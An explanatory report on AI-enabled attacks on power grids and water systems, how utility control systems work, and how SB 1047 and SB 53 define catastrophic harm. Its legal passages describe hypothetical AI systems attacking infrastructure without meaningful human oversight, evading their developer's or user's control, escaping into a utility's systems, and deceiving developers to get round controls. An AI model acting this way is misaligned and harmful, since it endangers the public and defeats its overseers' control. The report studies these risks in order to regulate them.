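# AI-enabled attacks on power grids and water systems as a named harm in frontier AI regulation

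## How power and water utilities are controlled and what sabotage requires

Several laws and bills on advanced AI treat attacks on critical infrastructure as among the worst harms a model could help cause. Critical infrastructure means systems, such as power and water supply, whose loss would seriously harm security, the economy, or public health and safety. California's SB 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in 2024, explicitly named such attacks. Other laws cover them only indirectly, through thresholds for deaths or property damage, or through provisions on what a model does on its own. Most of these rules apply to frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws identify these models by the amount of computing power used to train them.

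The rules respond to a concern that an AI model able to write software and find flaws in it could also help someone sabotage a utility. An attacker who has broken into a utility's computers still has more to do before causing a blackout or making water unsafe. Whether a model's help would get them that far depends on how utilities run their equipment and which of the attacker's difficulties the model can remove.

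### Office computers and plant computers

A utility runs two kinds of computer system: information technology (IT), which handles office work such as billing and email, and operational technology (OT), which runs physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do.

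Plant control systems are managed very differently from office computers. In an office, the main fear is that someone will steal or alter data, while in a plant, human safety comes first and the process second. A technician can restart a faulty office server, but restarting a control system may not be possible because the process has to keep running. Operators plan outages days or weeks ahead and test software updates thoroughly before installing them, so known flaws can remain unpatched for a long time. NIST estimates that office equipment lasts three to five years and control equipment ten to fifteen, sometimes longer. Much control equipment therefore dates from a time when nobody expected an outsider to reach it. GAO's *Electricity Grid Cybersecurity* (2021), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, noted that many older devices cannot check whether a command comes from a valid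 user.

Isolation used to make up for this, but it no longer does so reliably. Utilities have connected control equipment to office networks and the internet because remote access is very useful when pumps and pipes are spread over a wide area. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, his testimony to a House subcommittee for the same audit office, Hinchman (2026) said these connections make it easier for online attackers to reach critical operational systems.

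### A substation and a water plant at work

Power and water facilities both depend on control loops. A sensor measures a quantity such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and sends a command to a valve, motor or circuit breaker, which changes the process. Then the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, normally with little human attention.

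One level above the local controllers, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software to monitor and command equipment from a distance. In one NIST example, a control centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends out new set points as required. The operators see the readings on their screens. Between messages, the local controller keeps running on its own.

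Substations change the grid's voltage and direct the flow of power. An operator in the control centre can open a substation's circuit breaker to cut off a line, or close it to reconnect the line. Protective relays at the substation work without the operator, measuring current and voltage and tripping the breakers when they detect a fault, such as a short circuit. PJM (2025), which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, trains its staff to judge a relay scheme by whether it removes only the faulted equipment, and does so fast enough to keep the wider system intact. The scheme must also not trip breakers when nothing is wrong.

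Relays can act on their local programming without instructions from the control centre, so an attacker who takes over an operator's screen does not automatically control them. But relays are also programmable, and NIST lists interference with protection equipment as a possible incident because the machines it protects are costly and hard to replace.

Water treatment plants follow the same pattern, with control systems that Hinchman describes as reading tank levels, switching pumps on and off, adjusting pressure, adding chemicals and monitoring the water for contaminants. An attack could stop a pump or cause a wrong chemical dose, and GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2024) lists drinking water with unsafe levels of bacteria or chemicals as a possible result.

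Some industrial plants have a safety system, a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that forces the process into a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. Engineers traditionally kept it apart from the ordinary controls so that it would still work if they failed, although some modern designs let the two communicate. NIST associates the best-known type of safety system with chemical works, refineries and nuclear plants. A small waterworks may well have no such system. The Stack, a technology news site, reported in 2026 that researchers want a layer of physics-based safeguards for US water systems because they believe that even disconnecting the controls from outside networks is not enough.

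As a last resort, utilities can run their equipment by hand. NIST advises them to design systems that can fall back in stages, from full automation to closer human involvement to no automation at all, and several American water utilities have switched to manual operation after attacks. This takes staff who know how to do it, and Hinchman lists workforce shortages among the sector's problems. Manual operation also works better for some jobs, such as switching a pump at the pump house, than for clearing an electrical fault, which nobody can do by hand as quickly as a relay does.

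### From intrusion to damage

*The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) splits an attack on industrial equipment into two stages, which helps show where the difficulty lies.

Their first stage looks like ordinary espionage. The attacker researches the utility, gets into its office network, perhaps with a deceptive email or a stolen login, and sets up a reliable way to issue commands there. The attacker then looks for a route from the office network into OT and collects information about the plant from the company's own files. There can be a great deal of it, because engineering documents tend to be stored on office machines. A supplier's network may hold them as well. The stage ends when the attacker has compromised the control system and could go on to attack it.

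The second stage is an engineering problem. The attacker has to understand the particular plant, since each site configures its equipment around its own process, and then devise a change that will have the intended effect. Assante and Lee expect a serious attacker to test the method on similar or identical equipment, perhaps bought for the purpose. Experimenting on the live plant would risk discovery. This preparation can put a long gap between the break-in and the attack. The change also has to last once it is made. Relays or safety systems may counteract it, and operators who see odd readings will investigate, so an attacker who wants real damage may also have to falsify what the operators see.

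Controlling a device is therefore not enough to cause lasting harm. An attacker who opens a breaker can cut power to the customers it serves, but the utility can send a crew to close it again. To keep those customers without power for weeks, the attacker would have to wreck equipment that is hard to replace or strike again each time the utility recovers. Similarly, changing a chemical dose at a water plant hurts people only if the plant's monitoring and staff fail to stop it and a harmful quantity reaches the taps. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption as significantly easier than manipulating a process in a planned way or keeping the ability to attack again. GAO's auditors also said in 2021 that attacks on the grid's control systems may require unusual sophistication and knowledge, and that the scale of the possible impact on local distribution networks was unclear.

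Assante and Lee assume a properly designed network with many layers, which the typical plant probably lacks, so their analysis may not apply to many utilities. They point out that an attacker can skip the first stage if a utility has left control equipment directly on the internet. Putting safety systems on the same network as operations also makes a full compromise much easier. SANS Institute's *Webs of Deception*, a paper on defending small operators, adds that defenders have fewer chances to prevent an incident once the attacker is inside the control network. Small operators also have far fewer resources than a sophisticated attacker. Hinchman counts more than 153,000 drinking water systems in the United States, and federal regional staff told his office that a lack of basic precautions, such as changing default passwords, was a significant challenge in the sector.

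An intruder can also cause harm without much skill. Searching a control network for devices may cause communication equipment to fail, so a clumsy intruder could interrupt a process by accident. On a grid, a local failure can then spread. NIST describes a scenario in which the communications behind a transmission SCADA system fail, a large generator goes offline as a result, and the imbalance cascades into a wide blackout that also affects water treatment. An attacker could cause such a cascade by luck, but planning one is harder because the outcome depends on the state of the whole grid at that moment.

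### What American law counts as critical

Whether an outage is serious enough to count as an attack on critical infrastructure depends on law as much as engineering. Congress passed the basic U.S. definition of critical infrastructure in October 2001 as part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition, in 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), covers physical and virtual systems and assets that matter so much to the country that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on its security, its economy, or the health or safety of its people.

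Incapacity is enough under this wording, so a grid that is undamaged but switched off could qualify. The impact must be national, however, and the definition does not list assets or set a threshold in customers, deaths or dollars. The federal government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors, including energy and water, but that does not settle whether losing one town's waterworks would have a debilitating impact beyond the town. Congress also declared in the same section that it is national policy for disruptions to be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable", which suggests that it expected some disruptions and cared how long they last and how far they spread.

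Auburn University (2025) argued in an issue brief that the United States has broadened its use of the term "critical infrastructure" over thirty years, making it less useful for setting priorities. The Congressional Research Service (2026) still lists defining and identifying critical infrastructure as an enduring concern. The vagueness carries over into any AI law that uses the term. A developer who must guard against attacks on critical infrastructure needs to know whether the law covers an hour-long power cut in one district.

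### What a model could add

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success, speed or scale compared with the tools already available. Even an alarming answer from a model provides no uplift if the attacker could have got just as far with a search engine and a public manual.

A model may provide three kinds of uplift, which concern different attackers. It may give a novice a real chance of success at an attack they could not otherwise have attempted. It may help an expert who could have managed without it to work faster or with fewer colleagues. Or it may choose and carry out the steps itself, without a human, so the number of attacks no longer depends on the number of skilled people willing to make them.

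In *(Gen)AI Versus (Gen)AI in Industrial Control Cybersecurity* (2024), Zhang, Pal and colleagues wrote that AI could let people with limited expertise launch sophisticated attacks, and could let attackers in general work faster and in greater volume with less manual effort. They ran some simulations, but much of their case rested on what they expected or imagined the technology could do. Only tests and real intrusions can show whether such claims hold, and for which part of an attack.

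How much a model raises the overall risk depends heavily on which part of the attack it helps with. Suppose, with invented figures, that a novice has a 20% chance of getting into a utility's control system and, once inside, a 5% chance of causing lasting harm. The overall chance is 1%. If a model triples the chance of getting in to 60% but doesn't help with the rest, the overall chance rises to 3%. The risk has tripled, which means two more of every hundred such attackers succeed. Someone who hears only that the risk tripled may picture a much likelier event than 3%. Two extra successes could still be very serious if each one damages a city's water supply.

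In this example, even a model that made entry certain could not raise the overall chance of success above 5%, because 95% of attackers would still fail at the physical stage. Help with understanding and changing the process would raise that limit, as would weak safeguards at the target, even without AI. A model that works without a human could also lead to more successful attacks by making more attempts, even if each attempt still had a 1% chance of success. A thousand attempts would produce about ten successes, compared with about one from a hundred.

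## California's SB 1047 and the naming of attacks on critical infrastructure

SB 1047 had a federal forerunner in *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023), which told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing powerful AI models on their training plans, security and safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, after California's legislature had passed SB 1047, which used the same measure of computing power and a similar list of dangers.

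### The federal order of October 2023

Biden's order concerned "dual-use foundation models", meaning large models trained on broad data that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The order listed three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws in many kinds of target; and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards against the dangerous uses.

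The cyber example does not mention power or water. The worry behind it was how powerful and automated an attack could be, whoever launched it, while the weapons example reflected a fear that non-experts could suddenly do an expert's work. Finding and exploiting software flaws is mainly a way into a system, so a model could meet the cyber criterion without helping with the sabotage itself.

Elsewhere in the order, Biden told the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats, a grouping that California later used. He also told the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and at least once a year after that.

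Those yearly assessments had to consider how deploying AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. A utility takes on this risk when it lets an AI model run its pumps, for example. Rules about how utilities deploy AI do little to prevent the separate problem of an outsider using a model to attack a utility that has no AI of its own.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 basic calculations. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted that SB 1047 mirrored this threshold. A later presidential order, EO 14409 of June 2026, uses cyber capability instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the order calls for classified tests to determine which models are covered frontier models.

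### The case for listing infrastructure

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) opens with findings that warn that future AI could help create weapons of mass destruction, "as well as weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities". The bill then lists specific harms, with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure directly after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

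The bill paired cyberattacks with critical infrastructure partly because it covered only very large harms. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for an April hearing, stressed this high threshold. Ordinary hacking fell far short of it, but an attack on infrastructure was one of the few uses of a computer that might cause large enough losses.

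Wiener also told the broadcaster KQED, in *California Blinks*, that people were already trying to cause the harms in his bill, and that the question was whether AI would make it "even easier and smoother" to shut down the electric grid or build a chemical weapon. He was applying to the grid much the same reasoning about non-experts that Biden's order had applied only to weapons.

A model's advice could help an attacker, because few hackers have the engineering knowledge that sabotage requires. But the attacker would still need access to the plant and usually some way of testing the attack.

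A third argument would be that other services depend on power and water, so the harm can spread well beyond the utility, whereas an attack on an ordinary company mostly hurts that company and its customers. SB 1047 built some of this into its definition of critical infrastructure, which depended on how the loss of a system would affect everyone else. Wiener's statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, printed in the committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), did not make this argument or mention infrastructure at all. The argument is much stronger for a regional grid than for a waterworks that serves one town.

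The bill named attacks on critical infrastructure as a precaution against models that nobody had yet built. Wiener told the Senate committee that safety tests had found no hazardous capabilities in current models, only warning signs that much larger ones might have them. He said the largest models of the time had used about 10^25 calculations in training, a tenth of the bill's threshold. The committee also quoted the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, which argued that regulation would almost certainly come too late if lawmakers waited for concrete harm.

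### How the wording changed

The bill went through many amendments. Three versions show what happened to the infrastructure clause.

| Version | Term | Infrastructure harm | Allowance for help available elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Hazardous capability | At least $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Counted a harm only if it would be significantly harder to cause without the model |
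| June 2024 | Critical harm | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from such attacks | Left out harms from information that was otherwise publicly accessible |
| August 2024 | Critical harm | The same, where a model conducts the attack or gives "precise instructions" for it | Left out harms from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere |

The March version of the bill measured infrastructure attacks only in dollars. An attack on a water plant that killed hundreds of people but did less than $500 million of damage would not have met that clause, and could have qualified only under a catch-all for "comparably severe threats". For chemical and similar weapons, the bill counted only mass casualties.

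The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the $500 million figure was remarkably high and would be very hard to assess in early testing. It wanted the figure removed for cyberattacks. The objection about testing is sound. A laboratory can check whether a model gets into a simulated control system, but the cost of a real outage depends on the place, the weather and how fast crews restore service, most of which a developer would have to guess. However, removing the figure would have extended the bill to much smaller attacks and weakened the argument from scale.

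Lawmakers kept the figure, and in June the privacy committee added mass casualties as an alternative and replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm". Earlier drafts had used both terms, defining one by reference to the other.

The committee's most important change for infrastructure may have been narrowing the exception for help available elsewhere. The March test came close to measuring uplift, since it compared the difficulty of an attack with and without the model. The committee thought the test excused too much. Its example was a robot on a stabbing spree, which the old wording might not have covered because the robot's maker could have picked up a knife instead. Wiener and the sponsors said they had meant to excuse only information that people could easily find online, so the committee limited the exception to that. It admitted that the new wording was imperfect because, for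 instance, information found online might have come from another advanced AI.

Amendments made after June narrowed the bill by adding the phrase "precise instructions" and changing harms that a model "enabled" to harms it "materially enabled". In June it was enough for a model to enable a sufficiently destructive attack in some way, but by August the model had to carry out the attack or tell someone precisely how to do it.

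### The final text

The infrastructure clause of the final bill covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage "resulting from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure". The $500 million threshold would have risen with inflation from 2026. The bill defined neither "mass casualties" nor "damage", and the meaning of "damage" matters a lot for blackouts. If it includes customers' losses, an outage affecting a million customers reaches the threshold at an average loss of $500 each. If it means only broken equipment, the attack would have to destroy $500 million worth of it. A court would have had to decide, though the clause on autonomous crime gives some support to the wider reading because it referred specifically to "property damage, or property loss".

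The bill defined critical infrastructure as assets, systems and networks, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a "debilitating effect" within California on physical or economic security, or on public health or safety. The federal definition is based on effects on the whole United States, so a large Californian utility whose failure would have little effect on other states could meet the bill's definition more easily. The bill would not necessarily have covered a distant grid whose loss left California unharmed. A small town's waterworks might not meet either definition.

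The attack also had to result from a model "conducting, or providing precise instructions for conducting" it. The first case covers a model that chooses or carries out the steps itself, and the second covers a person who attacks using very specific advice from a model. A general explanation of how protective relays work would presumably not qualify as precise instructions, but a working plan for disabling them at a named substation would.

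Many plausible kinds of help fall between these examples. A model might write a deceptive email that gets an attacker into a utility's office network, then contribute nothing to the sabotage. The email is arguably part of a cyberattack, but the attack is on office computers, whose loss might not be debilitating to anyone outside the company, and the model has given no instructions for the stage that causes the blackout. A developer could reasonably argue that the clause doesn't cover this, even if the attacker would have failed without the email.

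Two other clauses could have covered attacks that the critical infrastructure clause did not. One applied to mass casualties or $500 million of damage caused by a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. An AI agent that attacked a utility on its own could have met that test whether or not the utility counted as critical infrastructure. The other clause applied to "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. It would have let the attorney general argue for including cases the drafters had not foreseen, but it would also have left developers less certain about what they had to test for.

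The legislature then excluded some harms, mainly those caused by information from a model that an ordinary person could reasonably find in sources other than a covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favourable to the bill, described this exclusion as limiting the bill to "marginal risks".

The exclusion for publicly available information could be hard to apply to an attack on a power station, because manuals for control equipment are often public, and so are many reports of past attacks. If a model combined twenty such documents into a plan that worked against one plant, the developer could argue that all the information was already available, and the attorney general could answer that the plan was not. The exclusion covered only information, so it would not have helped a developer whose model carried out the attack itself.

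Another exclusion covered harm caused by a model combined with other software, such as an existing hacking tool, if the model did not materially add to what the software could do. The last exclusion covered harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled. According to the section-by-section guide, judges would ask whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. This restores part of the comparison in the March version, but applies it to causation after an attack rather than to capability before release.

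The bill's definition of critical harm determined what developers had to do. The bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost above $100 million, and to some later versions of those models. Before training such a model, a developer needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Developers had to take reasonable care, whereas the June text had required "reasonable assurance".

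The bill mentioned critical infrastructure in two other places. It required a developer planning a shutdown to consider whether switching off its model might disrupt critical infrastructure, as could happen if utilities had come to depend on it. It also gave an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure a seat on the proposed Board of Frontier Models, which was to approve the state's regulations under the bill. Another seat was for an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

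### The dispute over the bill

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Senate committee that the bill would force developers into "speculative fiction" about dangers with "no basis in reality". The committee replied that leading AI scientists and executives had publicly warned of extinction. That is a weak answer for power and water, because a researcher can believe that AI might escape human control without knowing anything about substations. Wiener's reply that people already try to attack such targets is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much a model would help them. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from San José, asked for rules based on "empirical data", but the legislative debate offered very little of it on attacks on critical infrastructure.

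Supporters could fairly respond that the bill was designed to produce such data. It required tests before release, and much of what it asked for resembled testing that large AI companies had already promised the White House. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement released by Senator Scott Wiener's office, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, said that without such safeguards people might soon use AI for "shutting down the power grid, or creating biological weapons".

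A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill equated model size with risk, even though small models could be more dangerous than large ones. This objection applies to infrastructure, where a small model trained specifically on industrial equipment might help a saboteur more than a much larger general-purpose model.

Wiener defended the threshold by arguing that average performance rises predictably with computing power, although performance on any single task is less predictable. That is a reasonable argument for testing the largest models first, but it doesn't show that smaller models are safe. State officials could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test. A cheap model with dangerous skills could therefore have remained outside the bill.

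The Chamber of Commerce also wanted liability to fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee every misuse. That would be the natural starting point in many areas of law, but it leaves a gap for attacks on infrastructure, because the attacker may be abroad, unidentified or working for a foreign government, while the developer is an identifiable company. The exclusions were a partial concession to the Chamber's view, since they spared developers whose models had contributed little to the harm. Developers also had no duty to shut down copies outside their control, which helped companies that release open-weight models (those that anyone can download and run).

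Ghaffary (2024) reported in *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* that OpenAI opposed the bill and wanted federal rules instead. But Anthropic said the benefits "likely outweigh the costs" after Wiener adopted several of its amendments. Some critics of the industry thought Wiener had given up too much. He had dropped a provision that would have let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe, and the scientist Gary Marcus told KQED that the bill had become mostly symbolic. Under the final text, most fines required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, though courts could order a developer to change its conduct before then.

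### The veto and the state's own risk analyses

Both houses passed the bill at the end of August 2024, and the governor vetoed it on September 29. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the view that the state had no role in regulating AI risks to national security. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", when smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so.

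He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was operating in a high-risk environment, making critical decisions or using sensitive data, and that it would impose strict standards on even basic functions if a large model performed them. Judging a system by how it is used makes sense when a utility wants to hand its controls to AI. It works poorly for sabotage, because someone planning an attack on a water plant can use a general-purpose chatbot at home, a low-risk setting. If the state had regulated models only by where customers deploy them, it could have missed the attacker's chatbot.

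Newsom's last major reason for the veto was that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. Wiener called any suggestion that the bill had no basis in evidence "patently absurd" and complained that the governor's office had offered no such input while the bill could still be changed. On infrastructure, Newsom had the stronger argument. Wiener had evidence that models were improving and that larger ones might become dangerous, but not that they could help cause a blackout.

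Newsom pointed out that state agencies were already analysing potential AI-related threats to, and vulnerabilities in, California's critical infrastructure under Executive Order N-12-23, which he had issued in September 2023. The effort includes the state's assessments with energy and water providers, as well as SB 896, a 2024 state law on generative AI. Newsom's veto message reported no findings, so it did not show whether the agencies considered AI-assisted sabotage a serious danger.

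Unlike SB 1047, these assessments can draw on what a utility's engineers know, such as which pumps have backups and how long the town's tanks would last. An AI developer generally doesn't have this information. But the assessments place no duty on the company whose model an attacker might use. California imposed duties on developers in 2025 with SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk without naming attacks on critical infrastructure.

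## How American laws in force define catastrophic AI harm

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires frontier model developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but its definition of that risk has no separate category for attacks on critical infrastructure. An attack on a power grid or water system counts only if it could hurt enough people or destroy enough property and the model contributes in one of three specified ways. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same definition in laws that take effect on January 1, 2027.

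### The definition in SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the enacted text, gives the definition in full. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

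- gives expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human did it, murder, assault, extortion or theft;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets the threshold and arises through one of the routes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank's guide to the law, lists the casualty and damage figures next to the routes as if any one of them were enough. If a model acting on its own took down a utility's billing website for an afternoon, with no injuries and small losses, that would be a catastrophe on the guide's reading but not under the statute.

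The second route matters most for power and water, but it leaves a large gap. Suppose a saboteur asks a model for help with each step of an attack on a substation, carries out the attack himself and causes a blackout in which 60 people die. The model has helped with a cyberattack, but the second route does not apply because a human was in charge throughout. Nor did the model evade anyone's control. The first route covers expert-level help to a human, but only for weapons.

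The size of the gap depends on what counts as "meaningful" oversight, which the law does not define. For example, an attacker might choose a target, start an AI agent and leave it to work alone for a week. If choosing the target counts as meaningful oversight, the clause covers hardly any attacks by malicious users and mainly applies to models that attack on their own initiative. If it doesn't count, the clause covers many of the autonomous attacks that a criminal or a foreign government might launch.

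The third route requires neither a crime nor a cyberattack. It could apply if a water company put a model in charge of its pumps, the model stopped following operators' instructions, and the harm was large enough.

As with SB 1047, it is unclear how much of a blackout's cost counts toward the threshold. The codified definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, specify only that property may be "tangible or intangible", so a shop's lost sales may or may not count. Even if they do, an outage affecting a million customers would have to cost them more than $1,000 each on average, about twice SB 1047's figure.

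### What the law excludes

SB 53 excludes several kinds of risk from the definition. One is risk from information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a large general-purpose model. This wording largely closes SB 1047's loophole for information that came from another AI. It also makes it harder for a developer to argue that a model's attack plan was public just because the manuals it drew on were public.

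This exclusion matters mainly for the weapons route. It hardly affects attacks on utilities, because a model that only gives a human information is not carrying out a cyberattack, so the risk already falls outside the definition.

Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government, which would presumably include a lawful military operation that used a model to disable an enemy's power grid. A further exclusion, similar to a clause in SB 1047, covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The developer could rely on this exclusion if an attacker used an existing hacking tool and asked the model only to tidy up the tool's error messages.

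A fall in share prices does not count as property damage or loss. If a listed power company lost $2 billion of its market value after an attack, none of that loss would count toward the threshold.

### How assistance dropped out

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have covered many more attacks on utilities. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July hearing, describes a version built around "dangerous capability". One was the capability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", with no condition about human oversight. It would have covered the saboteur who attacked the substation with a model's help.

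That draft also counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". An attacker who used one method against dozens of small water systems might hurt only a few people in each town, but the draft would have let the state add the victims together. The draft set its casualty threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, which was higher than the final threshold.

A second analysis titled *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, shows that by September lawmakers had halved the bill's casualty threshold and removed assistance with cyberattacks from the harms it covered. A cyberattack now counted only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight. Lawmakers had also deleted the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so the state would have to argue that a campaign against many towns was a single incident.

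Neither version restored SB 1047's clause on infrastructure, although both committee analyses warn that attackers, including some working for states, could use AI against "critical infrastructure" such as power grids. The July analysis also describes a model that might "become autonomous and disrupt critical infrastructure".

Leaving out the critical infrastructure category does have an advantage. Under SB 1047, a court might first have had to decide whether a small town's waterworks was critical. Under SB 53, what matters is how many people the attack could hurt, whatever the target. If a model acting alone poisoned a town's water and killed 60 people, nobody would need to show that losing the waterworks had a debilitating effect on California. The more serious loss for utilities is that SB 53 also leaves out a model's assistance to human attackers, which excludes attacks led by humans however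 many people they kill.

The committee's explanation of the definition starts with the expert group that Newsom convened after his veto. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group. In its June 2025 report, the group advised lawmakers to concentrate on "marginal risk", meaning dangers beyond those society already accepts from earlier technology such as search engines.

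The committee argued that all three routes passed this test because each described something that once required expert knowledge. It wrote that a large cyberattack used to need a skilled computer scientist, whereas a frontier model can write the malicious code and also find exploitable flaws by itself. The model's ability to find flaws by itself supports a clause about autonomous attacks. But its ability to write the code makes up for a human attacker's lack of skill, and the final definition leaves that out. The committee's reasoning therefore supports the July wording at least as well as the wording that became law.

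Pressure from the bill's opponents probably explains more. The committee listed the narrower definitions among changes made "to address opposition concerns". It also listed the removal of independent audits, which would have been required from 2030. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further, while Anthropic supported it.

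The July wording can reasonably be criticized too, because almost any model that writes competent code can "assist in a cyberattack" somehow. The phrase would have done little to help a developer identify which of its models to worry about. SB 1047 had dealt with this by requiring "precise instructions" for an attack, and lawmakers could have used a similar phrase in SB 53.

### What developers must do about the risks that count

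SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its definition of catastrophic risk therefore mainly determines what a developer must assess, publish and report.

The law keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 calculations, despite Newsom's objection to covering only the largest models, and counts any later training by the developer toward that total. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

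A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The company chooses its own thresholds for these capabilities. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

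A company could meet these requirements without testing whether its model helps a person sabotage a water plant, because such help is not a catastrophic risk under the law. It would still have to consider whether the model could carry out a sufficiently destructive attack unsupervised. If the company voluntarily covered help to human attackers in its framework, the duty to follow the framework would arguably make that commitment enforceable.

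Large developers also have to assess the risks of using models inside their own companies. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The assessments could matter for infrastructure if an AI agent under development got out of the company's systems and into a utility's. The state keeps the summaries confidential, so the public would not learn from them that the company had thought this possible.

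The duty to report incidents is narrower than it may sound. A developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the Office of Emergency Services. AGORA's copy of the law lists the incidents:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results;
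- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

If an uncontrolled AI agent shut down a pumping station and injured one worker, the developer would have to report it. The developer probably would not have to report the agent for causing $50 million of damage if nobody was injured, unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The July draft would have required a report in the second case, because it covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage.

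A developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule covers only events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, so a developer that catches a user planning an attack on a grid would not have to tell anyone under it, even though a warning at that stage might be the most useful one a utility could get.

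Members of the public can also report incidents, so a utility could submit its own account. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. From January 2027, it must publish a yearly summary without naming the developers. These summaries may eventually show how often models cause serious harm, but they could omit many attacks on utilities because those attacks fell outside the definitions.

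Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first offence and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model trained with $100 million of computing. The $1 million maximum is small for a company with billions in revenue, though a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might harm it more.

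California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list help with attacks on power or water systems as a category, and the state has made no specific arrangement for revisiting that omission. Each year, starting by January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department could recommend covering smaller models, but it does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

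### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. The New York bill was then the stricter of the two. It would have banned releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

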